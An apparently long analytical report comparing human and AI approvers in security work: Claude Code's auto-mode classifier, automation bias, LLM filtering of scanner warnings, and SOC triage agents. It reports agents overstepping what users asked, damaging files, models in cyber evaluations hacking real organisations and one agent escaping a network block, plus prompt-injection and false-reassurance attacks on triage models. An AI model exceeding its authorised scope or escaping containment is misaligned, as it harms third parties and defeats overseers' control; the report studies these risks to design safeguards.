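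The table also tests the formula for blind second review. One approver caught 143 dangerous commands and the other caught 937, including 137 that both caught. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 978 dangerous commands, of which both approvers missed 35. They actually both missed 110, about three times as many, so a team that relied on the formula would have overestimated how well its combined checks worked.

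People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) notes that performance on many laboratory tasks declines substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, though it cautions that those tasks are often duller than office work. The drop could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one planted command and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

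Anthropic studied its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, with no data or job at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer on a live system, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study doesn't give false positives for the people or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Such overblocking is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier version of the classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% in March. Even with these limitations, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The result is good evidence that routinely clicking to approve commands is a poor defence against obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence about subtle dangers or about an engineer who carefully reviews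 a few important commands.

Anthropic's other comparison deserves less weight. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, the result could reverse if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, such harm would affect at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users also choose their mode, perhaps according to how risky the task is, and the grading model may have made mistakes.

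### Harder cases

The 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 real incidents in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% figure also can't be compared with a human rate, because some of the 52 incidents entered the collection when an employee refused the action. The collection also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history.

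In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test, focusing on that weakness. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they could cover and how much was at stake. The researchers placed items the user was entitled to change next to similar ones that belonged to somebody else. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 20% of the safe actions.

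This is partly because auto mode doesn't send some kinds of actions to the classifier, and some of the unsafe actions were of those kinds. The classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review, often because it lacked the information to tell which items the user had a right to change. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that ambiguous requests and missing context could let risky actions through.

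| Test | Dangerous actions | Classifier missed | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% | 86% |

These rates are compatible because a miss rate depends on both the approver and the cases. Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had allowed, and they stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's. They tested one model in simulated environments, using the version of auto mode available in April. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

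There is no figure for how people would have done on the same requests. A user knows which jobs are their own, so a person's advantage over the classifier may be greatest here. But they might also approve the wrong cancellation because it looks just like the right one. To find out, a company that gives its agents this kind of work would need to plant such cases itself.

Results from tests with deliberate attacks can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied Anthropic with synthetic attacks on auto mode, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks included some that Anthropic had used to make the improvements and others it never saw. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded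 against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test shows that the models resist these attacks and provides little evidence about the approver.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the August results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant prompts wear people out, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an ordinary-looking instruction that installs a malicious package. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Shall We Approve?* that an approver who reads only a command's text can't see what the command will do, which limits human reviewers as well.

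### Which questions to put to people

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes customers who do something similar. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

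This advice seems to conflict with the August study, in which people caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. It makes sense if the engineer knows the system, expects to answer for the outcome and has few enough approvals to read each one properly. None of the testers was in that position. A company that keeps human approval for its riskiest changes should plant test cases among those changes too, because people who take the job seriously may still miss many dangerous ones.

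The form of the question probably matters as much as the stakes. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. A plan is written in ordinary language, and users judge whether it matches what they want, which they know at least as well as any classifier. Many of those rejections must be requests to do the work differently, so the figure shows that users engage with plans but doesn't prove that they spot dangers in them.

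Developers seem to prefer this kind of involvement. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. Another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, before there is any command to approve.

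With command prompts, by contrast, users often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80, the user had already let the agent act without asking. Reports of damage can't show how often letting agents do this is harmless, but the practice is common. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. If a company adds more prompts after an incident, it may therefore drive its staff to turn them all off.

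### When people see the model's verdict first

Many security teams keep a person in charge but show them an AI verdict alongside each alert. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load, which is common in a busy SOC.

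The best evidence from security staff is a trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 real emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email with a short rationale, while a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible rationale.

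| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, verdict shown | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Correct | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Falsely "harmless" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Falsely "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

A false "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the threat. The differences in the first and last rows could be due to chance. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails but weren't significantly better at recognising the ones the agent had labelled correctly.

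Showing analysts the agent's verdicts reduces misses overall only if the agent mislabels less than about 17% of malicious emails. Let m be the share it mislabels. Analysts who see the verdicts miss 0.12(1 − m) + 0.46m of the malicious emails, and analysts without them miss 0.18(1 − m) + 0.17m. The two are equal when m is about 17%. This threshold is rough because it depends on the difference between 12% and 18%, which is uncertain.

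Bono concludes that having analysts recheck emails the agent has judged harmless brings little benefit, since they mostly agree with it. However, analysts who saw the agent's false "harmless" verdicts still caught 54% of those threats, and without a recheck nobody would have caught any. Whether rechecking is worth their time depends on how many threats the agent misses. The study has two limitations. Microsoft was testing its own product, and at least a fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious. Threats are rarer in a real SOC, so analysts there may be less suspicious of a "harmless" verdict.

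One remedy is to have people record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes longer, so a SOC might do it only for a random sample of alerts, which would also serve as a blind second review of the model. Explanations are less dependable. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but they can also increase it. A link to the log entry that shows whether an alert is harmless could therefore help, but a fluent paragraph arguing that the alert is harmless may increase over-reliance.

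In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than the models' tendency to invent facts. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that a trusted model might miss. The paper recommends experiments that compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, and vary whether the analysts see the model's reasoning, sources or confidence.

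## Judging the findings of static and dynamic analysis

Most warnings from static analysis turn out to be harmless. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the scanner that checks every code change at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and reports that more than 90% of its warnings are false positives. Checking a warning takes about ten minutes, and a second person rechecks any that a developer dismisses. A model that could clear false positives would save much of that time. But if the model dismisses a real flaw, that flaw stays in the code and nobody has a reason to look for it again.

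### One warning, five decisions

Handling a warning involves at least five decisions, and they suit different approvers.

| Decision | Who can take it | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the warning real? | Model, with fallback to a person and checks on a sample of its dismissals | A wrong "no" leaves a flaw that nobody is looking for |
| Can an attacker reach the flaw? | Model, if the answer only sets the deadline | The fix comes late |
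| How severe is it? | Deterministic check that looks up the type of flaw and the importance of the system | The flaw gets the wrong place in the queue |
| Fix it or accept the risk? | Person | The company carries a risk that nobody chose |
| Does it block the build? | Deterministic check that combines the other answers | A harmless change waits, or a flaw ships |

A team might block a build if the change adds a warning that is severe, reachable and either real or still undecided. Old warnings elsewhere in the program shouldn't block the build, since holding up an unrelated change doesn't fix them.

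### How a model judges one warning

Scanners find many flaws by following data from where outside text enters a program to where it could do damage. The four lines below are a Python adaptation of a Java test case that *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses as an example.

```python
name = request.args["name"]                    # line 1
settings = {"title": "report", "note": name}   # line 2
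title = settings["title"]                      # line 3
os.system("echo " + title)                     # line 4
```

Line 1 takes text from a visitor's web request, and line 4 runs a command on the server. If visitors could get their own text into that command, they could delete files. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, both flag the Java original. They detect that a visitor's text goes into the collection and that an entry comes out, but they don't track which one.

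A language model can settle the matter in five steps:

1. It turns the warning into a precise question: can a visitor choose text that line 4 runs?
2. It follows the data path. The visitor's text goes into "note", but line 3 reads "title", which holds the fixed word "report".
3. It reads the surrounding code to see whether anything else could put a visitor's text into "title".
4. It looks for an input that would make the attack work. Here there is none, because the command is always `echo report`.
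5. It gives a verdict with evidence: false positive, because line 3 reads a value that line 2 fixes.

A person can check that verdict in seconds, but it holds only for this version of the code. If someone changes line 3 to read "note", the flaw becomes real.

To judge a finding, the model in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) receives the flagged code, the scanner's data path, related functions and libraries, the rule's name and severity, and a direct question about one type of flaw. In one case, the scanner warned that a visitor's text could alter a database query. The model dismissed the warning because the program first converted the text to a whole number, which prevents the attack.

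The evidence for judging a warning is often in another file, so it helps if the model can search the project. Xiong and Zhang tested this on 50 warnings from five C and C++ programs, 22 of them false. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 8 of the 22 false positives when given a single prompt, and 21 when run inside SWE-agent, which lets it open files and run searches. When the researchers stopped the agent from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. It answered "unknown" for every warning it no longer judged correctly, which is fairly safe because those warnings can go to a person. Putting the files the agent had opened into a single prompt didn't help, so the improvement came from searching step by step.

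The question put to the model should stay narrow. DeepSeek Chat, a weaker model, did worse as an agent than with a single prompt on Xiong and Zhang's main benchmark. In 145 cases the agent reported a harmless program as flawed, usually because it had started looking for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much. Some of those problems may deserve attention, but they belong in a separate list.

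### What the best filters lost at Tencent

Du and colleagues collected 433 warnings that Tencent's scanner had raised about its advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. All the warnings concerned three common types of bug: using a pointer that points to nothing, accessing memory past the end of a block, and dividing by zero.

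The researchers tried four language models with several techniques. With a plain prompt, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false positives and dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. In the best technique, LLM4PFA, a static analyser works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the bug, and a model reads the code to judge whether they can all hold at once. For example, a division by zero on line 40 can't happen if the function always exits on line 30 when the divisor is zero.

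| Model used with LLM4PFA | False positives removed, of 328 | Real bugs dismissed, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% (about 26) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% (about 13) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% (about 22) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% (about 15) |

The two models that removed the most false positives also dismissed the most real bugs. An older detector in the comparison, LineVul, reached 76% accuracy by labeling every warning a false positive.

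Cost is hardly an obstacle. The language model techniques took 2 to 110 seconds to judge a warning, at a cost of $0.001 to $0.12. Judging all 433 warnings would cost $52 at the highest price, whereas people take about 72 hours to read them once.

Du and colleagues note that every model kept less than the 90% of real bugs that companies expect such a filter to keep. They suggest letting the model replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review. At present, the first round covers all 433 warnings and the second covers the 328 or so that the first dismissed, taking about 127 hours in total. If the model did the first round, people would read each warning once, in 72 hours. That would save 43% of the work, much less than readers might expect from "94 to 98% of false positives removed", but a person would still see every dismissal.

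The model's explanations could save more time. Du and colleagues estimate that checking a warning takes about three minutes with an explanation, down from ten. Some of that saving may come from people trusting the explanation, as the analysts in Bono's study did when the phishing agent was wrong.

The miss rates probably understate how often the models would miss bugs in general use. If both of Tencent's reviewers overlooked a bug, the dataset labels the warning a false positive, and a model that dismisses it is scored as correct. Du and colleagues also left out warnings that the reviewers couldn't settle, and most of the remaining ones involved short pieces of code. The functions where every technique failed were on average 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditions, so a company might send warnings in long, heavily branched functions straight to a person. Du and three of the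 co-authors also helped design LLM4PFA, which gives them an interest in its success.

Agrawal and Ahi report seemingly better results with SAST-Genius, which combines Semgrep with a small language model they fine-tuned on known flaws. They tested it on 25 open-source projects with about 250,000 lines of code. Semgrep alone produced 350 findings, of which 225 were false. SAST-Genius produced 190, of which 20 were false.

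They also report that SAST-Genius missed nothing, because it found all 170 flaws on their reference list. They compiled the list from expert analysis and public reports, and it contains exactly as many flaws as the system found. A real project probably also contains flaws that both the experts and the system missed, and the study can't count these as misses. The drop from 225 to 20 is decent evidence that the system reduces false alarms, but the study gives little idea of how many real flaws it would dismiss in other projects.

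### Which real flaws get dismissed

Xiong and Zhang measured how often AI agents dismiss flaws, using the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. The scanners together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs, and the best agent cut this to 6.3%. The same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 flawed programs, a miss rate of 22%. The rate depended heavily on the type of flaw.

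| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Script injected into a web page | 0.4% |
| Text injected into a database query | 1.1% |
| Text injected into a system command | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without encryption | 50% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Untrusted data mixed with trusted data | 77% |
| Weak hashing (scrambling data with an outdated method) | 85% |

The data path shows whether a warning about an injection flaw is correct. Weak encryption usually has no path to trace, because the code either uses an outdated method or doesn't. The agent may have treated many of these warnings as advice on good practice instead of reports of exploitable flaws. If a company has banned the method, no judgment is needed, and a deterministic check can enforce the ban.

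One remedy is to let the model dismiss only certain types of finding. If the agent could dismiss only the benchmark's five kinds of injection flaw, it would miss about 7 of 686 flaws, or 1%. This estimate is optimistic because the types were chosen after the results were known, and the benchmark's programs are small and artificial. A company would have to repeat the measurement on its own code.

Results on real programs varied widely. On the 50 C and C++ warnings, the best agent dismissed only 1 of the 28 real ones. On a sample of Java warnings, GPT-5 in another agent tool, OpenHands, recognised 28 of 30 false positives but dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same tool dismissed none of the 19 real flaws it saw but recognised only 12 of 31 false positives. The samples are small, and one person labelled most of the Java warnings, but the agent that removed the highest share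 of false positives in the Java test was not the safest filter.

Some false positives can be removed without a model. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes adjusting the scanner's rules to suit each project, for example by changing a rule so that it recognises code that makes outside text safe. The adjustments removed 409 of 500 false positives and kept 7 of 8 real findings. Eight real findings are far too few to measure how often the adjustments discard real ones, and someone has to write the adjustments. But the result is still a deterministic check, with rules that people can read.

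### When the model trusts a false reassurance

A triage model often receives code along with an analyser's notes, such as "line 12 checks this value". The main experiment in *Trusting the Tool* tested what happens when the notes are wrong. It used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a version with a known flaw and the fixed version. Eleven model configurations gave 16,572 verdicts. Some false notes claimed that a missing check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The experiment compared each kind with true notes about the same operations.

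False reassurances did much more harm than false alarms. They reduced the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. In a follow-up with seven other models, this share fell significantly for four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any model. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

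The models missed false findings mostly because they did not check them. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds.

Telling the model to treat reassurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points in a first test but by only about 8 points on new functions, and the smaller gain could be chance. It worked better to check every note in a separate call and then run an audit that showed which notes the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% on unseen functions and a second model's from 78% to 84%, though the second model's gain could also be chance.

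The effect could be larger or smaller in a real pipeline because the researchers invented the false notes, used isolated functions and mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning. The direction of the effect matters for triage because false reassurance leads a model to dismiss a real vulnerability, and that error is the least likely to be discovered. Agrawal and Ahi warn that an attacker could also cause such a dismissal through prompt injection.

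### Dismissing and prioritising

Suppose a scan produces 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. A filter that removes 95% of the 950 false warnings leaves about 48 of them. If it also drops 5% of the real ones, it leaves about 48 of those and discards two or three vulnerabilities. The team now reads about 95 warnings instead of 1,000, and half of them are real instead of 1 in 20, but the team can't tell from the shorter list that any vulnerabilities were discarded.

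Applying the Tencent miss rates to the same scan makes the loss larger.

| Filter | False warnings left | Real warnings left | Real warnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% removed, 5% lost | 48 | 48 | 2 or 3 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 57 | 44 | 6 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 19 | 38 | 12 |

A developer would probably prefer the last filter because two-thirds of the findings it keeps are real, but it also discards twice as many vulnerabilities as the filter above it.

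If the model only sorts the warnings, a real flaw that it ranks near the bottom gets attention late but stays on the list. A team therefore needs much weaker evidence to let a model prioritise warnings than to let it dismiss them. This advantage disappears if nobody reaches the bottom of the list, because an unread warning has the same effect as a dismissed one.

Dismissals should also lapse when any of the code they relied on changes. Xiong and Zhang cite research which found that 50.8% of the suppressions developers had written no longer matched any warning, because the code had changed. These leftover suppressions can hide later flaws. In the four-line example, a suppression on line 4 would still be there after someone changed line 3 to read the visitor's text.

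A person has to check a random sample of the warnings a filter dismissed to find out whether it is losing real flaws, preferably without seeing the model's reasons. In the first row of the table, two or three real flaws sit among about 905 dismissed warnings. A sample of 100 has only about a 25% chance of containing one, so a single clean sample is weak evidence that the filter lost nothing. Checking 100 warnings from each of ten such scans raises the chance of finding at least one real flaw to about 94%. At the GPT-4o filter's rate of loss, a single sample of 100 would contain a real flaw about three times in four.

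Each real flaw in such a sample represents about nine in the whole pile, so finding even one is reason to stop automatic dismissals and investigate. Sampling each type of flaw separately finds mistakes faster. The OWASP Benchmark contains only 116 harmless programs for weak encryption, so at most 116 of the agent's dismissals of that type could have been correct, and at least 45% were wrong. A reviewer who checked five of those dismissals would have had about a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

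### Confirming a finding by replaying it

Dynamic analysis can provide stronger evidence than an argument about code. When a program crashes or reveals a secret after a tool sends it an input, anyone can resend the input to see whether it happens again. A deterministic check can then replace a person's judgement of whether the finding is real.

The check needs a definite sign of success that the model can't fake. Suppose a scanner warns that visitors to a website can read files outside the public folder. The team starts a fresh copy of the website and puts a random string in a private file. A model writes a web request that is supposed to exploit the flaw, and a separate program sends it. If the reply contains the random string, the flaw is real. The model never sees the string, so it can't pass the check by printing it. After the developers fix the flaw, the same request should fail, and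 they can reuse it to test future versions.

SAST-Genius prompts its model to write an exploit for each finding the model judges real, and Agrawal and Ahi report valid exploits for about 70% of the exploitable findings. They also describe PoCGen, a system that writes candidate exploits from vulnerability reports and refines them by analysing and running the code. Xiong and Zhang's agent tried something similar without being specifically asked to. In 4 of 256 successful cases, it wrote a small Java program to test its reasoning, but none of the programs ran because the test environment had no Java compiler.

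A failed replay is weak evidence that a finding is false. If replay confirms 70% of real flaws, dismissing everything it can't confirm would miss the other 30%, a higher miss rate than that of any LLM4PFA filter at Tencent. Some flaws appear only when two events coincide, and others, such as weak hashing, may have nothing to replay. A successful replay should therefore confirm a finding automatically, and a failed one should send it to a person or back to the queue.

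Replay would confirm about 33 of the 48 real warnings among the 95 that the first filter left. People would have to judge the other 62, of which about 15 are real. Adding replay would cut human checks by another third without discarding any warnings.

Replay also can't prove that the flaw matters in production, where a firewall might block the request that worked on the test copy. Such a block affects the deadline for the fix, but the flaw remains and could become exploitable if someone changes the firewall.

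### Authorising targets and timing

A request that confirms a flaw in a company's own test copy is an attack if it goes to someone else's server without permission. No technical check can establish that the owner has agreed, so a person has to authorise the targets. The person who runs the service should also choose when to test, because a test can slow the service down or crash it. The SOC should know the time so that analysts don't mistake the test for an attack.

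Writing limits into the model's instructions is not enough. AI companies test their models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden piece of text on another machine in a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which such tests reached real organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look. But the test machines did have internet access.

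The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. The false statement in the prompt made things worse by leading the models to mistake the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

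The models did not reliably notice the mistake. When signs appeared that a system was real, one model carried on, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and only the third stopped. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents. It might well have, but whoever wrote that prompt could have made the same mistake about the network.

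Other companies reported similar failures. In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access during a test. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). All these tests involved the same contractor, so the failures may share a cause and can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

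A company that lets an AI agent test software can enforce the authorised scope with ordinary network controls:

- The network blocks all outgoing connections except those to the listed targets, and the permission ends when the test window does.
- Before each run, a script tries to reach an outside address from every machine the agent can use, and cancels the run if it succeeds.
- Invented companies use domain names that can't exist on the public internet, such as names ending in ".test".
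- A monitor stops the run at the first contact with an unlisted address.

The second control would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live among the measures that could have helped. A block on outgoing connections can also fail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in an earlier incident at OpenAI, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. The monitor should therefore run outside the environment the agent can reach.

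### Accepting a known risk

Sometimes a company knows that a flaw is real but decides not to fix it yet. Suppose a fix costs $6,000, and the flaw has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so leaving the flaw alone is cheaper if the company will retire the program within three years. A model can suggest the figures and do this calculation. But the 2% is a guess, and someone has to accept the risk that it is wrong on the company's behalf.

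That person should be whoever runs the affected service and controls the money for the fix. A developer who wants to ship a feature has a reason to play down the flaw, and a security analyst usually can't pay for the repair. If a whole team accepts the risk, each member can assume somebody else is watching it. A named owner can also add up the risks. Forty small flaws in one payments service may be too many, even if each looked acceptable on its own.

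The record needs the owner's name, the reason, any temporary protection and an end date. A deterministic check can reopen the decision on that date, or earlier if the flawed code changes or the owner leaves the company.

Accepted risks need a separate label from false positives. A developer under pressure to get a build through can mark a real flaw as a false positive, and the company then carries the risk without knowing it. A model can do the same without any pressure. If Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed weak encryption because it treated the warning as merely advisory, it in effect accepted a risk on the company's behalf. The dismissal form should therefore offer "not real" and "real, but accepted" as separate answers, and only the named owner should be able to choose the second.

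## Closing security alerts and containing attacks

A wrongly closed alert, unlike a wrongly dismissed scanner warning, can leave an attacker active inside the network. SOCs therefore need to decide quickly as well as correctly, and some wrong decisions, such as needlessly cutting off a server, cause damage themselves.

### Eight decisions from alert to closed case

The times below are rough and depend on a company's tools. If the suspect is an employee, a separate process applies.

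| Decision | Who can take it | How fast someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Group duplicate alerts | Deterministic check | Seconds, if the SOC keeps the originals |
| Gather context | Fixed queries, plus a model that picks extra ones | Nothing to undo, since queries only read |
| Judge the alert | Model, which may answer "uncertain" | Seconds, until someone acts on the verdict |
| Close or escalate | Model for alert types with a measured miss rate, otherwise a person | Seconds, but reopening helps only while the logs exist and the attacker hasn't finished |
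| Isolate a machine | Model within strict limits for laptops, person for servers | Minutes, though interrupted work may be lost |
| Disable an account | Model within strict limits for ordinary accounts, person for the rest | Minutes, though automated jobs that use the account may have failed |
| Notify people | Deterministic check for colleagues, person for customers and regulators | Never |
| Declare the incident over | Person | Minutes, but meanwhile the attacker keeps any access that the team missed |

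Grouping related warnings shrinks the alert queue more than any later step. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network that produced about 422,500 events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 warnings, and grouping left 85 alerts for a language model to judge. Better grouping also helped the model. In one simulated network, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when alerts were grouped in a simple way. It kept 67%, without raising more false alarms, when the software also used better-tuned rules and followed links between people, devices and accounts.

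Grouping alerts can also hide an attack if its alert joins a group that everyone considers harmless. The software company Elastic guards against this by rerunning its triage agents whenever a new alert joins a case, until an analyst takes over the case.

### How a structured triage agent works

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a triage agent at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It works in five steps:

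1. A fixed query summarises the network logs, including the number of events, the most common alert types and the busiest addresses.
2. A model reads the alert and the summary and picks up to four predefined queries, such as which addresses set off the most alerts. It may write one query of its own, and it must choose keywords for searching the login and system logs.
3. Ordinary software runs the queries. It allows only reading, only within the chosen time window, and returns only a few rows.
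4. A second call to the model summarises the evidence and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. A third call, which sees only that summary, answers "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asks for one more round of queries.

Keeping the verdict separate lets an analyst see exactly what it was based on. The agent can answer "uncertain" to hand a case to a person when it would otherwise have to guess.

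The researchers tested the agent on two half-hour periods of public logs from one web server, one during an attack that included scanning and password guessing, and one without an attack. They invented the alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". Each of four models judged each period 100 times. All four were small, and one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024. For comparison, each model also gave verdicts using only the alert and the step 1 summary.

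| Model | Attack called malicious, summary only | Attack called malicious, all five steps | Quiet period called benign, all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% |

The 93% accuracy that Eilertsen and colleagues report is the average for the attack period. The average for the quiet period is 57%. GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it also never closed the false alarm, so it would have saved analysts no work. Outright errors were rare, with 7 of 400 attack runs ending in "benign" and 2 of 400 quiet runs ending in "malicious".

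The zeros in the first column are less serious than they look, because three of the models mostly answered "uncertain". The paper's own figures show that GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku did so at least 99% of the time, and Qwen3 65%, although its text describes the zeros as attacks wrongly classified as benign. Only Gemma 3 always answered "benign", and it did so for both periods. The summary held too little evidence for the models to decide. The study is good evidence that a model needs to search the logs, but 100 runs on the same half hour measure the agent's consistency, not how often it would miss other attacks.

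### Where triage agents lose attacks

A larger test had much worse results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and had agents judge 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tested five common agent designs, all of which used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and could search the surrounding logs. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

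The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One design, ReAct, uses each result to choose the next search. It closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30% when at least one did. But a search can return nothing because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

A deterministic check could prevent agents from closing any alert whose searches all came back empty. Across the five designs, this would have sent 211 of the 602 attack alerts that the agents missed to people for review, along with 937 harmless ones. That is four or five harmless alerts for each real one, which seems acceptable. In a SOC where only 0.5% of alerts are real, the same rates would give nearly 200 harmless alerts for each real one, so it would be better to have the agent search again before sending the alert to a person.

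Asking the agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work between agents. One agent proposes a verdict with evidence, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or orders another round of searches. The third agent can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

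That result probably overstates how well AIDA works, because its designers had studied the earlier failures on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A fixed check that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but it means that the test provides little evidence about subtle attacks.

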